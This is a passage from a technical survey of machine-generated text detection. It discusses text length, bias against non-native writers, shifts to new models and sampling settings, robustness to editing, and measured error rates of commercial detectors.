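Using the top of the interval makes the rule lenient when data are scarce. If a developer tests only five machine texts and the detector misses all five, the interval still reaches 52%, which passes a floor of 50%. Using the bottom of the interval would be safer.

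The floor also doesn't depend on how common machine texts are. Flagging lowers the risk at a given length only if TPR/FPR exceeds the threshold for the likelihood ratio, which is 19 when 5% of texts are machine-made and both errors are equally bad. Binoculars at 200 tokens has a ratio of about 12. A detector with a TPR of exactly 80% at an FPR of 5% would pass the strictest of the three floors, but its ratio would be only 16, so it would make more mistakes than flagging nothing.

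None of these figures is a limit on detection in general. Janga and Zhan tested no trained or commercial detector, and they computed their scores with GPT-2 and two 7-billion-parameter Falcon models. The minimum-length formula also applies only to scores that average over tokens, whereas a trained network can use word order and phrasing. Even for averaged scores, extrapolation is risky. The formula predicts that a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 5% requires about 1,100 tokens if it is given the log-probabilities at 200 tokens, but about 6,000 if it is given those at 10 tokens.

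### Training on texts of different lengths

A neural network usually processes several texts at once, in a block of fixed width. Software adds padding after shorter texts, which the network should ignore, and cuts off anything beyond a maximum length. A detector that reads at most 512 tokens cannot use the rest of a long essay unless the developer splits the essay into parts and combines their scores.

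In 2019, Ippolito and colleagues cut all their excerpts to one of ten lengths, from 2 to 192 tokens, and trained a separate BERT classifier for each length. Every text in a training set had the same length, so length could not reveal the label. Accuracy rose from 55% on the shortest excerpts to about 81% on the longest when GPT-2 started without a human-written opening and sampled either from all tokens or from the most likely ones that together held 96% of the probability.

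The length needed for detection depended heavily on how the text was generated. When GPT-2 sampled only from its 40 most likely tokens, a classifier could label two-token excerpts with about 90% accuracy, because the first token was always one of the same 40. Starting each text with one human token removed this clue and reduced the accuracy to about 65%. Human readers needed more text than the classifiers. University students who had practiced were right 71% of the time even with all 192 tokens, and most of their errors on short excerpts came from mistaking machine text for human text.

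Training a separate classifier for each text length takes a lot of compute, so developers often train a single classifier on texts cropped at random. *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?* (2025) instead uses several classifiers, each for texts up to a certain length. Each new text goes to the classifier whose maximum length is closest to its own. Each classifier also trains on some texts of other lengths, because this improved the results.

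### Length as a misleading cue

If human and machine texts differ in length, a classifier can use length as evidence. The likelihood ratio of a text splits into two factors, one for its length and one for its words given that length:

Q(y)/P(y) = [Q(n)/P(n)] × [Q(y | n)/P(y | n)]

Like a difference in topic, the first factor is misleading outside the training corpora, for example when people write to a word limit.

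Xu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods*, found that ChatGPT's reviews were much longer than human ones when the prompt didn't specify a length. A RoBERTa classifier trained on these reviews tended to label short ChatGPT texts as human. When the prompts asked for 50, 100 or 200 words, the lengths became more similar and the problem largely disappeared. Xu and colleagues explain this with a simple model that places texts on a plane, with authorship on one axis and an irrelevant feature such as length on the other. The more the human and machine training texts differ on the irrelevant feature, the more the classifier relies on it, and the more often it tends to mistake unfamiliar machine texts for human ones.

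In other collections, the machine texts are the shorter ones, and short human texts are wrongly flagged more often. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that the human texts a classifier wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, against 421 for those it passed. The paper attributes this to short texts carrying little signal and the classifier leaning towards "AI" when unsure. The classifier may also have treated shortness as a sign of machine writing, since the machine texts it caught averaged 243 words.

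### The Kazakh test

Ozaman examined the effect in more detail in October 2026. In the Kazakh collection, 18.5% of machine texts but only 0.5% of human texts had fewer than 120 words, so length alone gives a text below that limit a likelihood ratio of 37 in favour of "machine". At the default threshold, mDeBERTa, a multilingual network trained on this collection, flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages and 24.4% of human passages cut to their first 50 words. Ozaman then added the output of two Kazakh language models to the training data. One of them, Sherkala, writes especially short texts, and the FPR on 50-word excerpts rose to 82.2%.

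The FPR of public detectors trained on English could rise or fall as passages got shorter. The FPR of Fakespot's detector rose from 25.5% on full passages to 87.6% on 50-word excerpts, while that of another detector, TMR, fell from 81.4% to 14.2%.

To weaken the cue, Ozaman cut half of the human training passages to lengths typical of machine texts, and 15% of both classes to excerpts of 40 to 120 words. By these shares, the ratio for texts under 120 words falls from 37 to about 1.3. At the default threshold, this length-matched training halved the FPR on 50-word excerpts, from 26.9% to 13.2%. (The starting figure is higher than 24.4% because this version had also trained on Kazakh in the Latin alphabet, which is due to replace Cyrillic.)

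The next table shows the results with thresholds calibrated for an FPR of 1%. From the third row on, each version adds one change to the version above it.

| Version of the detector | FPR, full passages | FPR, 50 words | TPR, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold of 0.5 | 7.6% | 24.4% | 99.5% |
| Threshold calibrated on full passages | 0.8% | 1.0% | 67.5% |
| Training on Latin script | 0.8% | 5.6% | 95.7% |
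| Length-matched training | 1.9% | 3.6% | 94.2% |
| Separate thresholds by length | 1.9% | 1.3% | 67.3% |

Length-matched training adds little once the threshold is calibrated. Separate thresholds account for most of the improvement, and on 50-word excerpts they gave a better result without length-matched training (an FPR of 1.5% and a TPR of 79.4%) than with it. The last row is also no better than the second on these excerpts, so in this case the two length corrections mainly repaired a problem that the Latin-script training had caused.

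With the separate thresholds, the detector missed more of the naturally short machine texts. The share of Sherkala's output that it caught fell from 69.3% to 61.3%. All of these thresholds are based on only 391 human passages, and the 95% interval for the final FPR on 50-word excerpts is 0.3% to 3.6%. The excerpts are also the openings of longer passages, and people may write differently when the whole text is 50 words long.

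### Short machine texts as partly unlabelled

Some short texts don't have a meaningful label. A person and ChatGPT may give almost the same one-sentence answer when asked for the date of American independence. Training a classifier to label one answer "human" and the other "machine" only fits it to noise.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, borrow a method for data in which only one class has reliable labels. Here the reliable class is human text, and short machine texts count as partly unlabelled. If a share π of the unlabelled texts is really human-like, the average loss from calling them all "machine" is too high, because it includes those texts. The method estimates the excess from known human texts and subtracts it:

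loss on unlabelled texts called "machine" − π × loss on human texts called "machine"

It adds to this π times the loss on human texts with "human" as the target label. Tian and colleagues combine the result with the ordinary classification loss, so training still partly uses the machine texts' labels.

They use a simple model to make π depend on text length. A confidence value starts at 1, which means "human". In a text of n tokens, each token raises the value by 1/n with probability 0.2 and otherwise lowers it by 1/n, but the value always stays between 0 and 1. The expected final value is π, which is 0.2 for a single token and about 0.4 for a long text. The assumed human-like share is therefore smaller for shorter texts, the opposite of what the argument about one-sentence answers suggests.

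The second part of the method creates short training texts by deleting each sentence with 25% probability. Tian and colleagues tested both parts with RoBERTa on ChatGPT answers from HC3, using full answers and single sentences averaging about 25 tokens.

| Training | F1, full answers | F1, single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.4 | 58.6 |
| Sentence deletion only | 96.4 | 82.8 |
| Partly unlabelled loss only | 97.5 | 45.3 |
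| Both | 98.4 | 85.3 |

Sentence deletion accounts for nearly all of the improvement on single sentences. The new loss adds 2.5 points when combined with sentence deletion, but lowers the score when used alone. Replacing the length-dependent π with a constant lowered the single-sentence score only from 85.3 to 83.5, a difference comparable to the variation between training runs. The experiment is good evidence for including short texts in training, but not for the formula for π.

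### Betting on a stream of texts

A platform that sees only short posts can wait for more from the same account before judging it. But it can't simply run an ordinary detector on each post and act on the first flag. With an FPR of 1% per post and independent errors, a human account with 100 posts would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once.

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, solve this problem with a game. The detector starts with a wealth of 1. In each round it draws a human text X from a reference collection, takes the next post Y from the account, and updates its wealth W:

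W_new = W_old × [1 + θ × (S(Y) − S(X))]

The stake θ sets how much the detector bets on the post scoring higher than the human text, and it can be negative. The detector must set θ before it receives that round's scores. An optimisation method adjusts θ after each round so that wealth grows quickly if the account's scores differ from the human ones. Limits on θ keep wealth from going negative. The detector classifies the account as a machine as soon as wealth reaches 1/a, which is 20 for an FPR cap of 5% and 100 for 1%.

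If both sources have the same average score, every bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1, whatever the stakes. The chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 5%, since otherwise a player who stopped there would have an expected wealth above 1. This result, Ville's inequality, allows the platform to check after every post and stop at any time.

Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, which limits the stake to 0.5, and every post scores 0.3 higher than the human text it is paired with. At the maximum stake, wealth grows by 15% per post and reaches 20 after 22 posts or 100 after 33. Real scores vary and the detector has to learn the stake, so it needs longer. If the average difference is Δ and no difference exceeds d, Chen and Wang bound the expected number of posts by a constant times

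(d²/Δ²) log(d/(aΔ)) + d⁴/Δ⁴

In their experiment, the stream was news about the 2024 Olympics, either real or written by one of three Google models, and the human reference texts came from XSum, a collection of BBC articles. With the best scores and ideal settings, the test recognised a machine source after about 100 texts. When it had to estimate its settings from the first 10 texts, it needed about 300 with most scores based on GPT-Neo, an open model. Some other versions of the test, including those using the two RoBERTa classifiers, exceeded the FPR cap because the estimate of d was too small and wealth could become negative.

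#### What the guarantee covers

The null hypothesis is that the account's average score equals the reference average, not that a person wrote the posts. One person's average will almost never match the reference average exactly, and given enough posts, the basic test will classify any account whose average differs as a machine. This happens even if the posts score lower than the reference texts, and so look less machine-like, because the stake can be negative.

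Chen and Wang therefore also allow the averages to differ by up to a margin ε under the null hypothesis. The cap then holds for every human account within that margin. Outside the ideal setting, they estimated ε by repeatedly splitting 20 XSum texts into two groups and comparing the groups' averages. This measures chance variation within one collection, not how much human writers differ from one another. A platform would need posts from many known human accounts to choose a sensible margin.

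If the platform limits the number of posts, the test can end with a random draw. If an account's wealth is 10 at that point and the target is 20, the test declares it a machine with a probability of 50%. The false-positive rate, averaged over the draws, stays within its cap, but a random draw is hard to defend as a reason for suspending someone. The platform can leave out the draw and keep the guarantee, but it will then miss some machine accounts that the draw would have caught.

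An instructor can't apply the same bets to successive sentences of one essay. Each sentence depends on the ones before it, so a bet that is fair on average may not be fair given what the writer has already written. Mandap and colleagues instead check one document repeatedly by dividing the FPR cap among a fixed list of checks. With a total cap of 1% split equally among twelve checks, this takes at least 1,199 calibration documents, compared with 99 for a single check. They give proofs but no experiments, so the method's power on real essays is unknown.

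Watermarks do allow bets on single tokens, because the secret key fixes the distribution of the test numbers on human text, regardless of how the words depend on one another. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) uses this to test a text as it arrives, and caps false positives no matter when the verifier stops. It reports that the method works well even when people have edited part of the text. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) develops a version that needs only one pass through the text. It also notes that Chen and Wang's test, unlike a watermark test, depends on human reference texts and a separate scoring function.

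## When the text comes from a source the training corpora did not cover

A detector's measured error rates apply only to texts from the sources behind its corpora. A student may write differently from everyone in the human corpus, which changes the false positive rate. The text may come from a newer model, or a person may have rewritten part of a model's output, and either one changes the false negative rate.

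### Many human sources instead of one

Up to this point, P has been one mixture of writers. But an instructor wants to know whether one particular student wrote an essay, and that student has a source of their own, P_θ, where θ stands for ability, background and habits. The null hypothesis becomes

H0: Y comes from P_θ for some unknown θ

Statisticians call this a composite hypothesis because it covers many sources. Each student has their own false positive rate, FPR(θ), and the usual FPR is the average of these rates over students.

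In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland of Griffith University applies the total variation bound to each student separately:

FPR(θ) ≥ TPR − TV(P_θ, Q)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine essays. It must then flag at least 75% of the essays by any student whose source lies within 0.05 of the machine source. If 10% of students are that close, the average FPR is at least 7.5%, or about 750 false accusations among 10,000 students. If the university instead caps every student's FPR at 1%, and the nearest student is 0.05 away, the TPR cannot exceed 6%.

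The inequalities are correct, but nobody has measured how many students are that close to the machine source. Garland calls the example illustrative, yet also argues that an overlap of 5% to 20% is plausible because detectors in a 2023 test flagged most essays by non-native speakers. That does not follow, because a better detector might have separated those essays from machine text. The paper makes the same point about trained classifiers, whose accuracy can prove that TV is large but never that it is small.

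A distance of 0.05 is also very small for a whole essay. Even a detector built from the exact source distributions of the student and the machine would have an FPR and FNR that add up to at least 95%.

The same bound can turn measured error rates into a limit on the overlap. The share of human texts by writers within a distance δ of the machine source is at most FPR/(TPR − δ). The best detectors that Desai and colleagues tested had a TPR of 97% and an FPR of about 0.01%, so at most about one in 9,000 human texts can come from a writer within 0.05 of the tested machine source. The texts were not a sample of student essays, but a claim that 10% of students are this close would need strong evidence.

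Garland also wrongly treats the distance between human writing as a whole and machine text as an upper limit on the distances of the closest students. Suppose one student always writes essay A, another always writes essay B, and the machine chooses between A and B with equal probability. Each student is at a distance of 0.5 from the machine, but an equal mixture of the two students' writing matches it exactly. The paper's appendix correctly states that the distance of a mixture is at most the average distance of its members.

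The example of the two students also shows that diversity can harm detection more than the bound for the nearest student suggests. If the detector may flag each student at most 1% of the time, it can flag essay A at most 1% of the time, and the same holds for essay B, so its TPR is at most 1%. In general, capping every student's false positive rate limits the TPR to the cap plus the distance between Q and any mixture of students. The limit disappears once the instructor knows the writer, because essay B is suspicious when it comes from the student who always writes A. This supports Garland's advice to build writing profiles from several submissions.

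### An audit by group and task

Garland recommends that universities measure error rates directly instead of trying to estimate TV:

1. Collect essays that students certainly wrote themselves, sorted by first language, degree programme, year of study and type of task.
2. Run the detector on each group and record its FPR.
3. Report each FPR next to the TPR on machine essays for the same kind of task.
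4. Repeat this for every type of task, since a 500-word summary leaves less room for individual style than a personal reflection.
5. Set thresholds group by group, and don't use the detector where it fails.

The first four steps are sound but need many essays. Even if the detector flags none of the 300 essays in a group, the true FPR could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. With 300 essays for each combination, four groups and three types of task would require 3,600 essays. The fifth step is harder to defend because a stricter threshold for one group lets more of that group's machine-written essays pass, and the university would have to judge students differently according to their first language.

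### Non-native writers and other groups

The best-known evidence of unequal error rates comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-generated but classified the eighth-graders' essays almost perfectly. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which were more predictable to a language model than the others.

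Those detectors are now out of date, and the two sets of essays differed in task and age group as well as in the writers' first language. Kirichenko suggests that part of such a gap may come from the conditions under which a group usually writes, because tasks with strict rules may make anyone's text look more machine-like.

Later tests have not settled whether detectors misclassify non-native writers more often. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. The same paper found only anecdotal evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for machine text. Kirichenko cites a 2026 comparison of sixteen systems in which essays by learners of English were labelled machine-generated more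 often.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compare two versions of each of 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, from before and after a native speaker edited the English. The author and content stay the same, so a change in the score must come from the language. The table shows the FPR of six of the 13 detectors they tested, at their default thresholds, on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they treat as free of modern AI.

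| Detector | FPR before editing | FPR after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

More native-sounding English led Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ to flag more manuscripts and MAGE to flag fewer, so the detectors do not all share one bias against non-native English. The very large differences between rows are due more to badly placed thresholds than to the writers. The test included no machine texts, so the 0% for Binoculars could reflect a very strict threshold. One of the three authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

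*BAID* (2025), a benchmark of bias in detectors, finds a similar lack of agreement for other groups. Judging by the paper's recall figures for human-written texts, the detector Desklib wrongly flagged 35% of texts by American Indian writers and 13% to 18% of those by other ethnic groups. Its rates for men and women differed by only one percentage point. The detector E5 flagged texts by writers with disabilities more often than those by other writers, while ZipPy flagged them less often.

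*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) argues that many detectors respond mainly to how predictable a text is to a language model, which would explain several of these results. Such a score roughly approximates Q(y), the numerator of the likelihood ratio, and leaves out P(y). Formal, polished prose is predictable, so it gets a high machine score even though people often write that way. A detector that Smirnov fine-tuned from ELECTRA, a network similar to BERT, flagged 70% of formal essays by native English writers at its default threshold. Correcting only the grammar of a non-native writer's essay raised the score by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

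Simple English and polished English can both be predictable, which may be why the disadvantaged group differs between tests. Not all detectors have this problem. When Smirnov compared formal with informal human texts, the log-rank score rated the formal one as more machine-like 91% of the time, but Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which correct for how predictable the context is, did so 45% and 33% of the time.

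### Models that were not in the training corpus

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, trained detectors on one collection and tested them on another. Besides HC3, with its ChatGPT answers, they used a version of ELI5 that pairs answers from a Reddit forum with those of Mistral-7B. They matched the lengths of human and machine answers to within 20%. These are the results for detectors trained on HC3:

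| Detector | AUROC on HC3 | AUROC on ELI5 | Accuracy on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.9994 | 0.974 | 80% |
| DistilBERT | 0.9968 | 0.958 | 88% |
| DeBERTa | 0.9913 | 0.876 | 57% |
| Small convolutional network | 0.9995 | 0.830 | 71% |
| Decision trees on features of style | 0.9996 | 0.863 | 73% |

Performance on HC3 barely predicts performance on ELI5. For DeBERTa and RoBERTa, much of the error came from the threshold. DeBERTa gave human ELI5 answers an average score of 0.85 and machine answers a score of almost 1. It still ranked most pairs correctly, but at a threshold of 0.5 its FPR was about 85%. RoBERTa's was about 41%, despite an AUROC of 0.974. The convolutional network erred in the opposite direction, giving machine answers an average score of only 0.53. A developer could not have predicted which kind of error would increase.

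The two collections differ in their human texts as well as in their models. DeBERTa's average score for human answers rose from 0.22 to 0.85, perhaps because the collections store and format the same kind of answer differently. A new topic or style can hardly explain the rise, since 69% of the HC3 questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5.

Baidya and colleagues separated the two changes by having five other open models answer questions from both collections. On HC3 questions, the RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT had an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.993 for all five. On ELI5 questions, DeBERTa's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.61, whichever model wrote the answers. Changing the collection therefore lowered AUROC more than changing the model did.

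A detector can still fail when only the model generating the text is new. In *Which LLMs are Difficult to Detect?*, Thorat and Yang (2024) kept the human essays the same and trained a separate classifier on each of eight models' rewrites of student essays. The classifier trained on Llama 2 13B had an AUROC of only 0.556 on essays from GPT-4o. The classifier trained on GPT-4o scored 0.987 on essays from Llama 2 13B and at least 0.977 on every model in the test. GPT-4o's essays were closer to human ones by two simple measures of vocabulary, so a classifier that could tell those apart could probably also separate the other models' essays from human ones.

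### The same model with other sampling settings

A single model counts as several sources, because changing the rule for picking tokens changes Q. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) generated texts from Llama 3.2 3B with 37 sampling settings. They trained RoBERTa on texts from one setting at a time and tested it on the others.

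RoBERTa trained on text sampled at temperatures below 1 was 95% accurate on text from those temperatures and 63% accurate on text from temperatures above 1. When it was trained on high temperatures and tested on low ones, its accuracy was 52%, which is near chance. Training on a mixture of all 37 settings raised accuracy to at least 95% on each of them.

Binoculars, which has no training corpus, had an AUROC of 0.993 on text sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.006 at 1.2. An AUROC near 0 means that its scores still separated human from machine text, but ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. This happened because Binoculars classifies less surprising text as machine-generated, and text sampled at a high temperature is more surprising than human writing. Dubois and colleagues note that a second threshold, for unusually surprising texts, would fix this. Much of the text sampled at 1.2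 was nonsense.

They then kept the same machine texts but replaced the human test texts with news articles from a different archive. The average accuracy of the detector trained on all 37 settings fell to 72%. If it still caught about 96% of machine texts, and the two classes were equally large, it must have flagged about half of the new human articles as machine-generated. Training on a wide range of machine texts evidently does not protect a detector against errors on an unfamiliar human source.

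### A bound on the error for new sources

Let P′ and Q′ be the new human and machine sources. By the definition of TV, moving from the old sources to the new ones cannot change the probability of a flag by more than the distance between them:

FPR′ ≤ FPR + TV(P, P′)
FNR′ ≤ FNR + TV(Q, Q′)

If both classes are equally common, the average error rises by at most half the sum of the two distances. Because TV considers every possible set of texts, it is usually close to 1 for long texts and the bound then says nothing. Learning theorists therefore use a weaker distance, which considers only the sets of texts that detectors of the chosen type could flag. Their general result, known as a domain-adaptation bound, has the form

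error on new texts ≤ error on training texts + divergence + λ

The divergence here compares the two collections without their labels. λ is the lowest total error that any single detector of that type could have on both. It is large if the collections' labels conflict, for instance if polished paragraphs are labeled "human" in one and "machine" in the other.

Mao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models*, prove a version for detectors trained on several models and several kinds of writing. With high probability, the error on unseen sources is at most the sum of

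- a weighted average of the errors on the training sources
- half the largest divergence between the human texts of any two training domains
- half the largest divergence between the machine texts of any two combinations of model and domain
- a constant C

The two divergence terms compare training sources only with one another, so C must include any effect of the unseen source. Mao and colleagues call C small, but it can't be small for every new source. Otherwise, if all the training sources were identical and the detector made no mistakes on them, the other terms would be zero and the theorem would guarantee near-perfect detection of any future model. The bound is therefore informative only when the new source resembles some mixture of the training sources.

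Mao and colleagues use the theorem to design a detector. They train it with a penalty on differences between domains and between models in the network's internal representation of the texts. This can help if the network discards topic and keeps signs of authorship. But a low divergence does not by itself show that the detector works, because a network that discarded everything would have a divergence of zero and an error of 50%.

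The bound also doesn't predict which new models will be hard to detect. Baidya and colleagues measured the distance of each of their five models from ChatGPT in DeBERTa's representation and compared it with the loss of AUROC. The correlations were negative, between −0.30 and −0.44. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the smallest KL divergence from ChatGPT and caused some of the largest losses. With five models, this is weak evidence of a negative relationship, but there was clearly no positive one.

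The theorem gives only an upper limit, so this doesn't contradict it. The direction of a shift matters as much as its size. Suppose human texts score 0 on average and ChatGPT's score 2, each source has a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1. The FNR on ChatGPT is then 16%. It falls to 0.1% for a new model that averages 4 but rises to 50% for one that averages 1, even though the second model is only half as far from ChatGPT.

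### How much editing a detector can tolerate

People often edit machine text or insert passages of their own. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, describe this with a model that Peter Huber introduced in 1965. Each token comes from the machine with probability 1 − e, and with probability e from any other distribution, which may depend on the text so far. The human hypothesis is composite, meaning that it covers a set of possible writers.

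Whether detection is possible depends on a single number:

D0 = the smallest value, over all human writers, of the largest log[q(x | s) / p(x | s)]

Here q and p are the machine's and the writer's probabilities for token x after the context s. For each writer, the formula finds the token that the machine overuses most, and D0 belongs to the writer for whom this overuse is smallest. Li and colleagues prove that reliable detection of long texts is possible if and only if

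D0 > −log(1 − e)

At e = 20%, the right side is 0.22, so for every writer in the set, some token must be more than 1.25 times as probable under the machine as under that writer.

A choice between two words shows where the boundary comes from. Suppose the machine uses each word half the time, while a person uses the first 40% of the time and the second 60%. The largest ratio of machine to human probability is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. If 20% of the machine's choices are replaced, its remaining choices make up 80% of the text, split evenly between the two words. If the replacements always use the second word, the totals become 40% and 60%, which match the person's distribution, so no detector can do better than guessing at any text length. If only 10% are replaced (e = 10%), the first word still appears at least 45% of the time, and a detector can identify the machine from a long enough text.

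Under the theorem, detection fails even without editing (e = 0) if the machine source is identical to one of the human writers, because D0 is then zero.

The boundary is too optimistic as a forecast for essays. D0 depends on the single most overused token in any context. If a model used one phrase 100 times as often as every person, D0 would be at least 4.6, and detection would remain possible until edits replaced 99% of the tokens, even if the phrase occurred only once in a million words. The theorem gives no minimum text length, and the test that reaches the boundary requires the set of human writers and the value of e, which nobody knows. Li and colleagues also assume that each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and that any token possible for the machine is possible for every writer.

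The model allows edits only to machine text, so the theorem doesn't cover essays that a person writes and a program corrects. Such essays would raise the FPR.

### Why limiting single tokens helps

When a detector averages a score over tokens, a few extreme tokens can change the result. Suppose the score is the log-probability, which averages −2 on machine text and −3 on human text, and the threshold is −2.5. If edits replace 5% of the tokens in a machine text with words that score −14, the average drops to −2.6 and the detector classifies the text as human. If the detector treats every score below −6 as −6, the average is −2.2 and the detector still classifies the text as machine-generated.

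This is called clipping, and it also discards evidence of human authorship, since people use surprising words too. If 2% of the tokens in human text score below −6 and none scores below −14, clipping raises the human average by at most 0.02 × 8 = 0.16, compared with 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 for the edited machine text. In general, clipping widens the guaranteed gap when e is larger than the share of human tokens it affects. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and for some range of e, the clipped test becomes perfect as texts grow longer, while the worst-case TPR of the original test goes to zero.

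The test of clipping used texts of about 220 tokens from three open models, with randomly placed passages replaced by human writing. The table shows true positive rates at a target false positive rate of 5%, averaged over nine combinations of model and dataset. "Entropy gap" compares each token's surprise with its expected surprise, as in the test of Radvand and colleagues.

| Score | Unedited | Unedited, clipped | 20% replaced | 20% replaced, clipped |
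|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 92.0% | 92.5% | 58.8% | 85.7% |
| Entropy gap | 91.6% | 87.5% | 61.5% | 84.6% |
| Log-likelihood–log-rank ratio | 71.2% | 67.7% | 22.3% | 48.5% |
| Log-likelihood | 62.6% | 59.7% | 9.2% | 16.8% |
| Rank | 70.7% | 65.4% | 0.1% | 21.5% |

The gains on edited text are large, and performance on unedited text drops by at most about five percentage points. Binoculars had no drop on unedited text.

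On RAID, whose texts underwent many kinds of alteration, clipping helped much less. Binoculars gained less than one percentage point at every level of editing, and nothing on paraphrased texts. Paraphrasing probably changes many tokens slightly, whereas clipping only protects against large changes in a few tokens. The RAID results are also somewhat favourable to clipping, because Li and colleagues tuned it separately for each kind or amount of alteration, and a user wouldn't know which applied to a given text.

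### What new corpora can and cannot repair

Recalibrating on new human texts can correct a misplaced threshold. DeBERTa ranked most ELI5 answers correctly but flagged about 85% of the human ones, so a threshold calibrated on human ELI5 answers would have removed most of the false positives, though it would also have lowered the TPR somewhat. Ozaman likewise concludes that a developer could fix the causes of most failures on Kazakh texts. However, new corpora can also introduce accidental cues. In the Kazakh collection, the placeholders for removed e-mail addresses and telephone numbers occur only in human texts.

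Adding new machine texts to the training corpus fills gaps in its coverage of models and settings, as the mixture of 37 sampling settings shows. Similarly, when Thorat and Yang trained one classifier for each type of writing on text from all 27 models in a collection, the classifiers' average AUROCs were between 0.975 and 0.988. But a developer can collect a model's output only after the model is released, so every detector has to rely for a time on whatever it learned from older models that also applies to the new one.

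Smirnov argues that this is mainly predictability, the same feature that leads detectors to flag formal human prose. To catch 90% of text from unfamiliar models, the ELECTRA detector had to flag 69% of formal human texts from other collections, but only 13% of those from the same domain. None of the training methods Smirnov tried removed this bias without weakening detection of new models or shifting the harm to other writers, though untested methods might still work. The gap between 69% and 13% suggests that human texts from the right setting would help a great deal.

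More training data cannot help a detector tell a writer from a machine if their texts follow the same distribution or if editing has erased the differences. In those cases the instructor needs evidence from outside the essay, such as drafts, earlier work or a conversation with the student.

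## Error rates measured on current detectors

Universities and publishers mostly use commercial detectors, whose training corpora outsiders can't inspect. Outsiders therefore have to measure a detector's error rates by running it on texts of known origin. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, did this with three commercial products (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and with the RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 output.

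Jabarian and Imas used a human corpus of 1,992 passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote 1,992 passages of similar content and length. For each detector and genre, they chose the threshold that maximized TPR minus FPR. Each cell below gives the FPR, then the FNR averaged over the four models.

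| Genre | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% / 0.4% | 2.4% / 3.3% | 1.7% / 1.0% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% / 0.8% | 1.0% / 4.0% | 2.2% / 3.3% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0% / 0.4% | 0.5% / 2.4% | 0% / 0.7% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% / 0.2% | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.3% / 0.4% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% |
| Novels | 967 | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 1.0% | 0.3% / 0.2% |

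RoBERTa did far worse, with an FPR between 31% and 78%.

These figures are too favourable, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors. The thresholds also differ greatly between genres. Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels. A user couldn't know these thresholds in advance.

### Policy caps

Using one threshold for every genre is more realistic, but a score of 0.5 means different things on different detectors. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose comparing detectors under a "policy cap", a maximum FPR set by the user. The user adjusts each detector's threshold to stay under the cap, then compares the resulting FNRs. This applies the Neyman-Pearson criterion to choosing a detector. The next table shows both approaches, with the range of FNRs across the four models.

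| Detector | FPR at a threshold of 0.5 | FNR at a threshold of 0.5 | FNR with FPR capped at 1% | FNR with FPR capped at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.1–0.4% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% | 100% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.8–23.0% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | 99.5–99.8% | 99.7–99.9% |

At a threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. Loosening the threshold while keeping the false positive rate at or below 1% reduced the miss rate to 14%. RoBERTa appears to miss almost no machine-generated text at 0.5, but only because it flags nearly every text, including those written by humans.

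Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram can meet a 0.5% cap on FPR and still detect machine text well. GPTZero's FNR is 100% under that cap, but the evidence against it is weaker than this figure suggests. GPTZero gives nearly every passage a score close to 0 or 1, so its FPR is 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and it can meet the cap only by flagging nothing. That 0.7% comes from about 14 human passages flagged as machine text, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 1.2%. Another sample of human texts could easily have put GPTZero under the cap, with an FNR below 3%.

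The strictest cap on the false positive rate, 0.01%, is too low for a corpus of this size. At that setting, Pangram flagged one human passage, which is 0.05% of the total and five times the cap. The conformal rule would require at least 9,999 human texts for a cap this low.

### Very short and disguised passages

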